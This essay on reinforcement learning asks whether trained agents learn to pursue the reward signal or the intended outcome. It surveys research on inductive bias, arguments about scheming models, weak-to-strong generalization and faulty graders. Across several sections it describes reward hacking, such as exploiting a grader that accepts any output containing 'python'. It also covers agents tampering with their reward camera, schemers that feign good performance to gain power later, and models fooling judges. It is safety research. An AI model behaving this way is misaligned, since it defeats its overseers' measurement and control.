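Agents and classifiers learn from different feedback, which could matter a lot. A classifier receives the right label for every training example, whatever it answered, but an agent receives a reward only for what it did. Training therefore can't compare the agent's actions with ones it never tried.

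Take an agent that chooses among several options, each with an adjustable score that determines its probability $p_i$. If option $i$ earns reward $r_i$ and the average reward is $\bar r$, a policy gradient update changes the option's score, on average, in proportion to

$$p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Training reinforces an option only slightly if the agent rarely tries it, even if the option is as good as any other. Suppose two correct answers each earn a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the agent starts with a strong tendency to give one of the correct answers.

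| | Familiar correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| After training | 98.8% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The familiar answer was 20 times as likely as the rare one before training and about 380 times as likely afterward, although both always earned the same reward. By the end of training, the average reward is close to 1, so the updates favoring either correct answer are tiny. The agent's initial tendencies can therefore determine which of two equally rewarded solutions it favors, separately from any effect of how easy each is to compute.

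### What pretraining makes easy

A language model's initial habits come from pretraining. In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) analyze what happens to those habits under *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which an automatic check marks each solution right or wrong. They represent a chain of reasoning as a path made up of steps. A path is easy if the pretrained model is likely to take every step, and hard if at least one step is unlikely. In their setup, easy paths also solve more of the problems than hard paths do.

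They prove that several standard training methods will, given enough time, make the probability of every hard path arbitrarily small. The trained model then nearly always fails on problems that only a hard path can solve, even if the pretrained model sometimes solved them. A small simulation produced the following shares of paths on the training task.

| Model | Easy valid paths | Hard valid paths | Invalid paths |
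|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary policy gradient | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Discarding solutions that are already likely | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% |
| Penalty for departing from the pretrained model | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% |

The last two methods preserved the hard paths but left many more invalid paths. Bu and colleagues caution that their model is too simple to apply directly to large language models. "Easy" here means what the model already tends to do, which is not what it meant in the classifier experiments.

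Cruz, Pona and colleagues ran an experiment closer to those on classifiers (*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, 2023). They used PPO to train the language model GPT-2 to continue movie reviews. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The reward was high for a positive continuation if the rating was above 6, and for a negative continuation otherwise. In the basic version of the task, the word "review" followed the rating exactly when the rating was above 6, so it served as the shortcut.

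Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they measured in advance how easy each feature was to use. They trained a classifier to detect the feature from GPT-2's internal state and calculated how many bits it needed. When the two features always agreed in training, models earned more reward on prompts where the features disagreed if the core feature was easier to detect than the shortcut. They then added prompts that contained the shortcut without the core feature. In the three tasks below, they needed more of these prompts when the core feature was harder to detect relative to the shortcut.

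| Task | Share of contradicting prompts the model needed |
|---|---|
| "Film" versus "movie" | 1% |
| Rating | 5% |
| Counting spaces | 50% |

These figures come from prompts with the shortcut alone. Prompts with the core feature alone never appeared in training, and on most tasks the models handled them poorly even after training on many contradicting examples. The models had learned when not to use the shortcut, but had not learned to rely on the core feature. On the space-counting task, training with a large share of contradicting prompts seems to have taught the model to write negative text every time. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs in which training failed, and tested only one shortcut at a time.

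Work on much stronger models supports the same conclusion. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles that ask for a general rule. As the puzzles became harder, models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, increasingly listed individual cases instead of finding the rule. Models trained without such rewards did not.

### Goals inside the game

In all the game experiments, the competing goals were things in the agent's surroundings. The agent had to choose between a coin and the end of a level, or between a line and a gem. The Procgen agents received only pictures of the game, so they could not observe the reward directly.

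Rohin Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though its observations included the negative rewards it was earning. An agent that pursued reward would have had good reason to stop.

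Even that agent could raise its reward only by visiting the spheres correctly. The gridworld and Procgen agents also had nothing like the card to hold in front of the camera. Their choices are evidence about which of two outcomes an agent will pursue when both earn the same reward, but none of these agents had the option of pursuing the reward signal itself.

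## Is the reward or the outcome easier to learn to pursue?

The experiments on classifiers and game-playing agents suggest that when two solutions earn equal reward, training usually favors the one that is easier for the network to use. To predict whether an agent will pursue the outcome or the reward signal, we need to know which goal is easier for it to use, and that depends on the kind of agent.

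Some agents, like those trained on the Procgen games, start from random weights and never receive their reward as an input. Others learn a *value function*, which predicts how much reward will follow from a situation, and use it to choose between plans. A language model has already read about tests, human raters and reinforcement learning before its reward training begins. For each kind of agent, we can ask whether it can observe the reward signal, how well each goal predicts reward, how many bits it takes to state each goal, which goal the agent learns first, and how much reasoning each goal needs at every step.

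Predictivity is the easiest of these factors to settle, and researchers disagree much more about the others. The stored reward predicts itself perfectly, while the outcome predicts it only as well as the instruments or graders measure the outcome. In a simple game, the two predict it equally well because the program computes the reward exactly. With human raters, the stored reward has a small advantage because raters make mistakes.

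### The case for the signal

Cohen and colleagues' argument that a sufficiently advanced agent would favor the signal rests on several assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview with Hear This Idea. Four of them bear on which goal the agent ends up with:

- The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it takes the value of information into account.
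- It doesn't start out considering the outcome hypothesis far more plausible than the signal hypothesis.
- It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.

Cohen defends the assumption about forming hypotheses with the example of an agent that plays each of a long series of unfamiliar video games 50 times. To do well, the agent has to spend its first few attempts at each game guessing what earns points and testing those guesses.

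Whether a test is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose it costs $c$ in lost reward, and that if the signal hypothesis is right, acting on it gains $g$ in each of the next $n$ rounds. An agent that gives the hypothesis a probability $p$ should run the test if, roughly,

$$p\,g\,n>c$$

In the box and camera example, holding up the card for one round instead of distributing the vaccine reduces the agent's reward by 0.03 if the signal hypothesis is wrong. If it is right, the agent gets 0.42 more per round by using the card. With 1,000 rounds left, the test is worthwhile if the probability that the signal hypothesis is right is above about 1 in 14,000. Cohen describes an agent that shouldn't run the test because it considers the other hypothesis a billion times more likely than the signal hypothesis and cares only about its next five rewards. At those odds, the test would be worthwhile only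 if about 71 million rounds remained.

The argument therefore depends mostly on how implausible the agent finds the signal hypothesis beforehand. Cohen thinks an agent that only plays chess would find it very implausible. "Reward comes from winning" is much simpler than "I am on Earth, and reward comes when a certain computer records a win". But an agent whose work already requires a detailed understanding of computers and cameras needs few extra bits to represent the signal hypothesis. Marty and colleagues suggested something similar about classifiers, that pretraining can shorten the description of a complex solution.

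Designers could try to make the signal hypothesis less plausible by holding up cards during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen points out that the hypothesis "reward is what the camera sees, unless somebody presses the button" would still fit all the data. Each such measure makes the signal hypothesis a little more complex, and Cohen would like researchers to study whether enough of them could stop an agent from considering it.

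Cohen regards goal misgeneralization as a failure to keep considering more than one hypothesis. An agent that has always found a star at the right of the screen should, when the star is at the left, try either the star or the right side and then use the reward to decide which to pursue. Cohen expects agents that can't do this to be limited in how advanced they become. But the classifier experiments suggest that trained networks often commit to one hypothesis. Shah and colleagues' networks, for example, lost no confidence when the researchers shuffled the complex features, so they weren't holding a second hypothesis at a low probability. Rational planning under uncertainty is more plausible for a language model, which can write out both hypotheses and compare them.

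Another argument that the signal is easier to learn to pursue is that "get reward" fits every task, while an agent that pursues outcomes needs a different goal for each kind of task. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that a preference for simplicity might therefore favor reward-seeking, since one motivation could produce highly rewarded behavior on every task using fewer parameters. But the goal is less simple outside training, where nobody computes a reward. The agent would then need a further rule, such as pursuing the reward it would have received in training or the approval of whoever is watching, and both rules fit the training data equally well.

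### Reward strengthens what came before it

Turner argues the opposite in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward changes an agent by strengthening the computations that led to the reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is processing images of trash, so training strengthens its rules for recognizing and grabbing trash. The robot may later learn enough to realize that it could press the button itself, but by then its choices come from computations about trash, and training hasn't strengthened any computations about the button. It may even avoid the button if it can foresee that pressing it would train it to stop putting trash away.

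Training would strengthen thoughts about reward if the robot had them from the start, but Turner argues that we have no reason to expect that it would. If the room happened to be blue, training would equally strengthen a rule like "put the trash away if that will make the wall blue", and we don't expect a robot to begin with that rule either.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the policy with the most reward, but only if the agent explores thoroughly enough to find out what every action leads to. Turner notes that a person who learned this way would be bound to become a drug addict. A robot that never presses the button doesn't meet this condition, because it doesn't learn what pressing it brings, so the theorems don't necessarily contradict Turner.

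Turner accepts that a robot pressing the button by chance early in training would become more likely to press it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a similar case. The researchers rewarded agents for satisfying internal needs and gave them an easy action that reset those needs. The agents learned to use the reset and stopped solving their task, even though solving it was the best policy under the same reward. In a newer experiment, the researchers used a search algorithm to find a better reward function, then retrained the agent with a free reset available. It learned the task less well than agents that had only the task reward.

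These agents raised their reward without doing the task, as we would expect if their goal were the reward signal. But the agents in the earlier experiment also gave up reward they could have earned by solving the task. A habit strengthened by training explains this better than a plan to maximize reward.

### How far the comparison with gradient starvation goes

Turner's argument resembles gradient starvation, in which one feature leaves little error to drive the learning of others, and in a simple case the two share part of a formula. Suppose an agent can either do a task, for a reward of 1, or not do it, for a reward of 0. Let $x_o$ be the activity of a computation about the outcome and $x_s$ the activity of a computation about the signal. Their weights, $w_o$ and $w_s$, determine the probability that the agent does the task:

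$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_o x_o+w_s x_s)}}$$

On average, a policy gradient update changes the signal's weight in proportion to

$$p\,(1-p)\,x_s$$

For a classifier with logistic loss, the corresponding push is $(1-p)\,x_s$. Both pushes shrink toward zero as $p$ approaches 1. If computations about the outcome raise the agent's success rate from 50% to 99%, the push on the signal's weight falls from $0.25\,x_s$ to about $0.01\,x_s$. To this extent, Turner's argument describes gradient starvation.

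But Turner also argues that the robot starts with no computation about reward. In that case $x_s$ is zero, so the gradient on the signal's weight is zero even while the agent is failing. The gradient starvation experiments don't cover this case, because their classifiers received both features as inputs from the start.

The rest of the resemblance is only an analogy. Pezeshki and colleagues proved their result for features of a definite strength in a fixed set of labeled data, whereas a goal has no obvious strength of that kind and an agent's data changes with its behavior. Gradient starvation also protects whichever computation develops first, so it supports Turner's conclusion only if computations about the outcome come first. If a language model begins reward training with an active computation about what graders like, the same effect would protect the goal of pursuing the reward signal.

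In a 2023 note, Turner narrowed the claim to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. In 2025, Turner added that the original argument had overlooked how pretraining could supply thoughts about reward early in reinforcement learning, and that training on human feedback may well strengthen them.

### Does predicting reward mean pursuing it?

Cohen thinks part of this dispute is about words. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen treats "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it wants to win at chess" as the same claim. For Cohen, it matters whether the agent treats some observation as evidence about what it should be doing, and whether it can tamper with that observation. An agent that learns new games has to watch the score, and a chatbot might rely on a user typing "perfect, that's great". Either agent could come to pursue the observation itself, which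 would be a signal goal, without having any concept of reward. This reply applies only to agents that keep finding out what their task is, which the Procgen agents didn't do after training.

Cohen also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at earning reward without trying to earn it. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly don't pursue it. Cohen replies that evolution is slow, and that future algorithms will much more quickly discard policies that earn less reward. But that would remove an agent with an outcome goal only if it earned less reward than an agent that pursues reward, not if the two earned the same.

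A stronger reply to Turner is that designers train value functions to predict reward, so an agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward seems to pursue reward by construction.

*Reward Function Design* accepts that training makes the value function approximate the reward, but points out that the two diverge in unfamiliar situations and that the value function chooses the plan. In its example, a person avoids a highly addictive drug because their learned values count against taking it, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people with an addiction take medicines such as naltrexone to bring their reward system into line with their values. Taking the drug would update the person's learned values, but for some plans, such as one to edit the reward function, an update afterward would come too late.

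A value function can also learn a shortcut. In CoinRun, the critic's predictions came to depend on the end wall instead of the coin. An agent that planned with those predictions would head for the wall, which is neither the intended outcome nor the reward signal.

Such an agent might also get stuck on a step toward the outcome. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The learned function gave reward at the top of the ladder, before the agent had earned any real reward, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. It could collect that reward repeatedly, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. Value functions are designed to give high scores to intermediate states like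 this, since reward tends to follow them.

*Reward Function Design* describes a trade-off in how long to train a value function. Stopping early may leave the agent with a misgeneralized goal, while continuing may fit its values to the reward so closely that it exploits every error in the reward. Classifiers changed in a similar way as they were given more data, moving from a shortcut to the core feature and then past it.

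### How many bits does a goal take?

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training could produce *schemers*, models that perform well in order to gain power later. It compares schemers with models that pursue what the designers reward and models that pursue the reward itself, so many of its arguments also apply to outcome and signal goals.

Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of "simple". It can mean that a short program could reproduce what the network computes, though the program's length depends on the programming language. It can also mean that the network uses few of its parameters for the computation. Some people use "simple" to mean only that something has a high prior probability, but then simplicity can't explain why training would favor it.

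Carlsmith uses the parameter version to estimate how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or one millionth of the model. But a capable model needs concepts of both the task and the reward, whichever it pursues. The only extra parameters it needs are those that connect the concept it pursues to its choices. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, it can point to any one of them with a 50-bit address. At one parameter per bit, the choice of goal makes a difference of about 50 parameters.

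Carlsmith concludes that differences in simplicity between goals may be very small. How much they matter depends on why training favors simple solutions. If simplicity helps because it frees parameters for other uses, then 50 parameters in a trillion hardly matter. But if each extra bit halves the share of weight settings that produce a solution, a goal that needs 50 extra bits would be about $10^{15}$ times rarer.

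The task and the reward probably differ by much less than 50 bits, because both are prominent during training. In an illustration by Carlsmith, the task is at address 12,634 in the model's list of concepts and reward is at address 35,364. If address length grows with the logarithm of position, the two differ by only 1.5 bits, which would make the task about 2.8 times as likely under the halving rule. The addresses are invented, and swapping them would make the same calculation favor reward.

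### Counting the goals that fit

Carlsmith also discusses an argument that doesn't require measuring complexity. A model with almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, could have a reason to perform well in training so that it gains power later. Far fewer goals of other kinds would produce equally good performance. If training picked at random from all the goals that lead to good performance, it would probably pick one of these long-term goals, and the model would be a schemer.

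Carlsmith is hesitant about this "strict" version, because training may select one class of models over another regardless of how many members each has. For example, if Bob likes Mexican food best, he may go to the only Mexican restaurant in an area with ten Chinese ones. Even if schemers outnumbered other models by $2^{100}$ to 1, training could overcome those odds in 100 steps if each step ruled out half of the remaining goals. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which scheming deserves substantial probability because many goals lead to it and we lack a strong reason to rule it out. His overall estimate of the probability of scheming was about 25% for goal-directed models that are somewhat above human level, understand their situation and come from standard training methods.

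*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) rejects both versions because the same reasoning gives a false prediction about ordinary learning. In one experiment, a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. The number of functions that fit those problems is about 430 million digits long, and almost all of them give wrong answers to new problems. Counting therefore predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but the network generalizes. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favor one. The probabilities it assigns depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

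The box and camera have the same problem. If we count one outcome goal and one signal goal, each gets a probability of 50%. If we instead count the display, the camera reading, the number on the wire and the value in memory as separate signal goals, the outcome goal gets 20%, even though the training is the same.

In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes defends a different kind of counting, one that treats counting and simplicity as equivalent. A shorter description fixes fewer bits, so more complete settings of the bits match it. Counting this way doesn't predict that networks will fail to generalize. However, the argument is only as reliable as its measure of simplicity, and for the task and the reward we have nothing better than invented addresses.

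The research on underspecification and shortcuts supports Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments, since networks strongly favor some solutions over others that fit equally well. It gives less support to their conclusion that scheming has perhaps a 0.1% chance of arising spontaneously. The new addition problems came from the same source as the training problems, and many networks that pass such a test fail when conditions change.

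### Short to state, slow to compute

Bits measure how long a goal takes to state, but the classifier experiments show that something short to state can still be hard for a network to compute. "Which way is it pointing?" is about as short as "What color is it?", yet Scimeca and colleagues' networks needed over 200 times as many weights to learn orientation as to learn color. Networks were also slow to learn Qiu and colleagues' rule, which takes only one sentence to state and depends on whether an even number of ten inputs are negative.

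"Get reward" is also short to state, but acting on it can take a lot of work. The agent has to predict what the grader will reward in its current situation. Usually the grader will reward doing the task, so the agent then has to work out how to do it, just as an agent with an outcome goal would.

Carlsmith estimates how much of a network's computation a schemer would use to work out that performing well now will help it later. If the network carries out 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, ten steps of this reasoning take up 0.1% of them. By the earlier estimate, a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith therefore expects the extra reasoning to matter more than the simpler goal, but calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of steps and the other a share of parameters. A model may also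 be able to reason in parallel or store the conclusion for later use. An agent that wants reward for its own sake doesn't need the schemer's extra reasoning, though it still has to think about the grader.

Carlsmith also compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one for love of the work and the other for money to spend on paperclips. The first will probably develop better habits and a better eye for the work. Carlsmith uses this as an argument against schemers, and groups models that care about reward with models that care about the task. But the argument also gives outcome goals some advantage over signal goals, because the useful habits concern the bricks rather than whoever pays for them.

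Belrose and Pope also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when it notices subtle signs of an opportunity. An agent that pursues the reward signal would need to make a similar switch when a way to tamper with the reward appears. But the tendency toward gradual functions has exceptions, such as Wu and colleagues' experiment, where one pixel was enough to change a network's answer most of the time.

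If a goal can be short to state but hard to compute, we can't use the number of bits in each goal's description to predict which one training will favor. Measuring how fast a particular agent learns each goal separately would be more informative. Researchers could train one copy of the agent with reward only for holding up the card and another with reward only for improving the world, then compare how many episodes each copy needs.

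### Agents without a single goal

An agent might also earn high reward without having one goal that explains everything it does. Belrose and Pope think that goals are a way of describing patterns in behavior, and that a trained network is more likely to contain many habits that depend on context than a separate part that stores its goal. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots, which are usually flies. Following another philosopher, Alex Rosenberg, they reply that nothing inside the frog has content precise enough to distinguish the two. If goals are tendencies to behave in certain ways, though, an experimenter can still answer the question in practice by showing the frog a black dot that isn't a fly.

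Even an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals, they expect the winning plan to exploit the classifier's errors, for example by having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect the planner to hack the computer that runs it, because the features the classifier learned from past lawsuits wouldn't give such a plan an extreme score.

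*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes agents that combine several motivations, each active in some contexts. If developers use only a few kinds of reward function, an agent could earn the maximum reward with one motivation for each. For example, it might try to pass the tests when it writes code, which is a signal goal, and try to be helpful when it chats, which is an outcome goal. Context-specific habits are also fast because they don't require reasoning about reward, but they work less well in situations that none of them fit.

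### Three kinds of agent compared

A language model's existing abilities also affect which goal it learns first. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes training in which a model earns some reward for a correct answer, the intended outcome, and some for putting the answer in the required format. If the problems are too hard, the model quickly learns to earn the format reward, which is within its ability, while its accuracy stays near zero.

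Pretraining can also make the outcome easier to learn to pursue. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that developers may make the intended goals especially prominent to a model by describing them in a written specification. It also says many current models probably finish reward training without trying some of the cheats that would have earned them more reward, so their behavior stays closer to that of the pretrained model.

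The table applies the five factors to each kind of agent.

| | Policy trained from scratch that never observes its reward | Agent that plans with a learned value function | Pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it observe the signal? | No | Indirectly, through predicted reward | Often the tests or instructions, though not the score itself |
| Which goal predicts reward better? | Equal if a program computes the reward exactly | Equal until an instrument fails | The signal, slightly, because graders make mistakes |
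| Which takes fewer bits to state? | The outcome, because the agent has no concept of reward | The signal, if predicted reward counts as the signal | Nearly equal |
| Which does it learn first? | The outcome or something that goes with it, unless exploration finds a shortcut | Steps that lead to reward | Either, depending on pretraining and the difficulty of the task |
| Which needs more reasoning? | The signal | Neither, because the agent scores every plan anyway | The signal, slightly |
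| Which is easier to learn? | The outcome or something that goes with it | Predicted reward, which may match neither goal in new situations | Unclear |

Turner's argument is strongest for policies trained from scratch, and Cohen's for agents that can reason about where their reward comes from. For language models the differences are small, and some favor learning to pursue the reward while others favor the outcome, so which goal a model learns could depend on details such as the wording of the instructions or the order of the training tasks. Copies of the same model might then differ, as the copies of BERT did, and a few grader errors that reward one goal more than the other could determine which one a model learns.

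## What happens when training includes cases where reward and outcome differ?

When the grader makes an error, pursuing the reward and pursuing the outcome no longer earn the same reward. If a program that doesn't work can pass its tests, an agent that pursues passing the tests can earn more than one that pursues working programs, and the failure becomes structural in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. Cases that separate the two goals can also favor pursuing the outcome, as the randomly placed coins in CoinRun did, provided the reward is correct in those cases.

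### How many errors does it take?

The description-length formula gives a rough answer. Suppose the grader misjudges 1% of cases. An outcome model predicts each verdict from whether the agent did the task, so it can do no better than give the correct verdict a probability of 99%. Its average cost per case, in bits, is

$$-0.01\log_2 0.01-0.99\log_2 0.99\approx 0.08$$

A signal model also predicts which cases the grader gets wrong, so it needs no extra bits to record them as exceptions. If predicting those errors makes the signal model 1,000 bits longer than an outcome model, its total description length, including exceptions, becomes the shorter of the two after about 12,400 cases.

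| Share of cases misjudged | Cost to the outcome model, bits per case | Cases until the signal model is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12,400 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 2,100 |

If the grader made a tenth as many errors, the switch would take only about seven times as many cases. The 1,000-bit figure is also a guess. A language model that has already learned how software tests go wrong might need only 50 extra bits, which would bring the switch after about 620 cases.

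The calculation assumes that the errors are predictable. If they are random, the signal model can't predict them either. It could store a list of past errors, but listing a random 1% of cases takes about 0.08 bits per case, which is as much as the list would save. The outcome model's total then stays 1,000 bits lower however long training lasts. If the errors are partly predictable, so that the signal model can narrow them down to a tenth of the cases, and the grader misjudges 10% of those, the switch comes after about 29,500 cases.

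This is an analogy from supervised learning, and we shouldn't use it to forecast when an agent's goal will change. The formula penalizes a learner for every verdict it fails to predict, but agents are rewarded for what they do. An agent that pursues the outcome misses reward only when it could have gotten more by exploiting an error. If it never tries the exploit, the missed reward has no effect on training.

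### Students that outperform their teachers

Learners don't always pick up their supervisor's mistakes, even predictable ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had small language models supervise larger ones, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on the right answers to a task, then used its predictions on new examples, mistakes included, as training labels for a larger model. The larger model could learn to do the task or to predict the small model's answers. The small model's labels correspond to the reward, and the right answers to the outcome.

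They measured how much of the gap between the two models the student recovered:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on the correct answers. In an experiment with image networks, the supervisor scored 56.6%, the student scored 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 42% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, whereas a student that copied every one of the supervisor's labels would have recovered none of it.

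On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. Adding a loss term that strengthened GPT-4's confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. On the task that reward models perform, predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, the students usually recovered only about 10%.

The students did copy some errors. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires the right answers. Burns and colleagues point out that ordinary training on unlimited data should end in perfect imitation of the supervisor, which agrees with the description-length calculation. *The Capabilities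 and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes that the student should avoid excessive training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping, stronger regularization and the students' greater capacity among the existing explanations for the students' success.

Burns and colleagues tested which errors students copy by changing which labels were wrong while keeping the number of wrong labels the same. When the supervisor was a simple classifier that used some of the student's own features, the student could predict the supervisor's mistakes and hardly improved on its accuracy. When the researchers instead flipped the same number of labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In the most extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every prompt, and the share of the gap that students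 recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Even with the confidence term, students recovered only about 5%.

That last test most closely resembles the situation of an agent that can observe its grader, since the student could predict the label just by reading it. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behavior well, which would make human errors easier to imitate than the small models' errors were.

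*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), a later theoretical paper, analyzes students that can represent only certain patterns. Such a student inherits only the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent. In one example, two supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but one produces a student with an error of 3 and the other a student with an error of 6.

Shortcuts in the data can also cancel the student's advantage. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) considers data with a minority of unusual examples, such as cows in a desert. In the paper's model, a student with enough labels always outperforms its supervisor if both train on data with the same share of unusual examples, but if the shares differ, the student can fail to outperform it even with unlimited labels.

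### Errors that an agent can learn to trigger

The kind of error matters in reinforcement learning too. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a grader's errors random if they depend only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if they also depend on something else about the question or answer, such as a particular word.

Random errors shrink the reward for good work without creating a better alternative. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that the grader accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a right one. On average, a right answer then earns more than a wrong one by

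$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

If the grader flips 40% of its verdicts, a right answer gets an average reward of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. Learning is slower, but the best policy is still to answer correctly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors. In one, a model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of questions improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of math problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A different model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

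*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title partly on experiments that drew new random errors each time a question came up. The paper notes that these experiments don't model a grader's persistent blind spots.

Egashira and colleagues studied blind spots in graders by training two small language models to add and subtract decimals. One faulty grader accepted any output that contained the word "python", whether the answer was right or wrong. The models learned to write something like computer code, followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report an accuracy of 0.6% with this grader, against 85.6% with a correct one. When the grader accepted any output containing "Certainly" instead, accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, because a model can begin with "Certainly" and still work out the answer.

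The effect of a trigger phrase depended largely on how often the model already used it and whether outputs containing it tended to be right. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers became rarer during training and did no harm. The grader's initial error rate did not reliably predict final accuracy. One grader accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, and restricting it to those on one side lowered its initial error rate but led to worse final accuracy.

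Wrongly rejecting correct answers did less damage. When the grader rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved.

The studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey show a similar pattern. Programming tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward by about 8 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems, and the models did not learn to exploit the tests' errors over 800 training steps. When training used an AI judge that could be fooled, performance collapsed with 5 of 10 random seeds, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty answers. An agent can therefore gain reward by exploiting a predictable error, but chance can determine whether it finds the exploit.

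### A better check is also a signal

Designers can try to correct the reward with a better check. Suppose an inspector visits the box and camera in every round, records the state of the world, and replaces the reward with that record. If the agent holds up its card, the camera reads 1.00 but the inspector writes 0.55. Let $v$ be the inspector's record and $k$ its weight in the agent's prediction:

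$$\hat r=a\,w+b\,d+c\,m+k\,v$$

The ordinary rounds still require the four weights to add up to 1. The round with the card requires

$$0.55\,(a+b+k)+1.00\,c=0.55$$

Together, these equations give $c=0$, so the agent can no longer fit its training data by predicting reward from the camera. The remaining constraint is $a+b+k=1$, which the agent can satisfy by putting all its weight on the inspector's record. If the inspector also corrects the reward after the agent rewires the display, then $b=0$ and the constraint becomes $a+k=1$. A second inspector who checks the first would add another term to the sum. The reward always comes from some record, so an agent that pursues that record fits the data perfectly.

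This regress proves that reward data alone can't make the outcome goal the only one that fits. It doesn't prove that the agent will pursue the newest check, because both goals again fit the data equally well and inductive bias determines which one the agent learns. Better checks could even favor the outcome goal, since an agent that pursues the record has to learn how each new inspector works, while the outcome stays the same. If the agent can't deceive the inspector or alter the record, it can raise the record only by improving the world, which makes the inspector as good as the magic box.

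A better check can restore performance without removing the habit it was meant to correct. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty graders with a correct one. Where the faulty grader alone had made accuracy level off too low, using the correct one every ten steps mostly solved the problem. Preventing the collapse required using it every second step. Yet in most cases the models kept triggering the faulty grader's error until it accepted everything. They had learned to combine the trick with correct arithmetic, because the correct grader did not penalize the trick. A check therefore has to lower the reward for pursuing a signal goal in order to weaken that goal.

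Some agents also learn to fool the better check. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a model with AI judges and used a separate "gold" judge as the standard for good work. When the training judges were reasoning models, the trained model produced answers that fooled the gold judge too. Using a better judge also doesn't fix bad criteria. In another study, a strong judge was used to train a model to satisfy a list of criteria. The model scored well on them, but judges without the list preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

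### Training on the worst cases

Even a correct reward has little influence if the cases that separate the goals are rare. An agent whose wrong goal earns it 0 instead of 1 in 1% of its training levels loses only 0.01 on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests training methods that aim to minimize the agent's worst shortfall instead:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_\theta\;G(\pi;\theta)$$

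$G(\pi;\theta)$ is the regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. An adversary searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. The agent in this example has a regret of 1 in the levels that separate the goals, so the adversary selects those levels more often.

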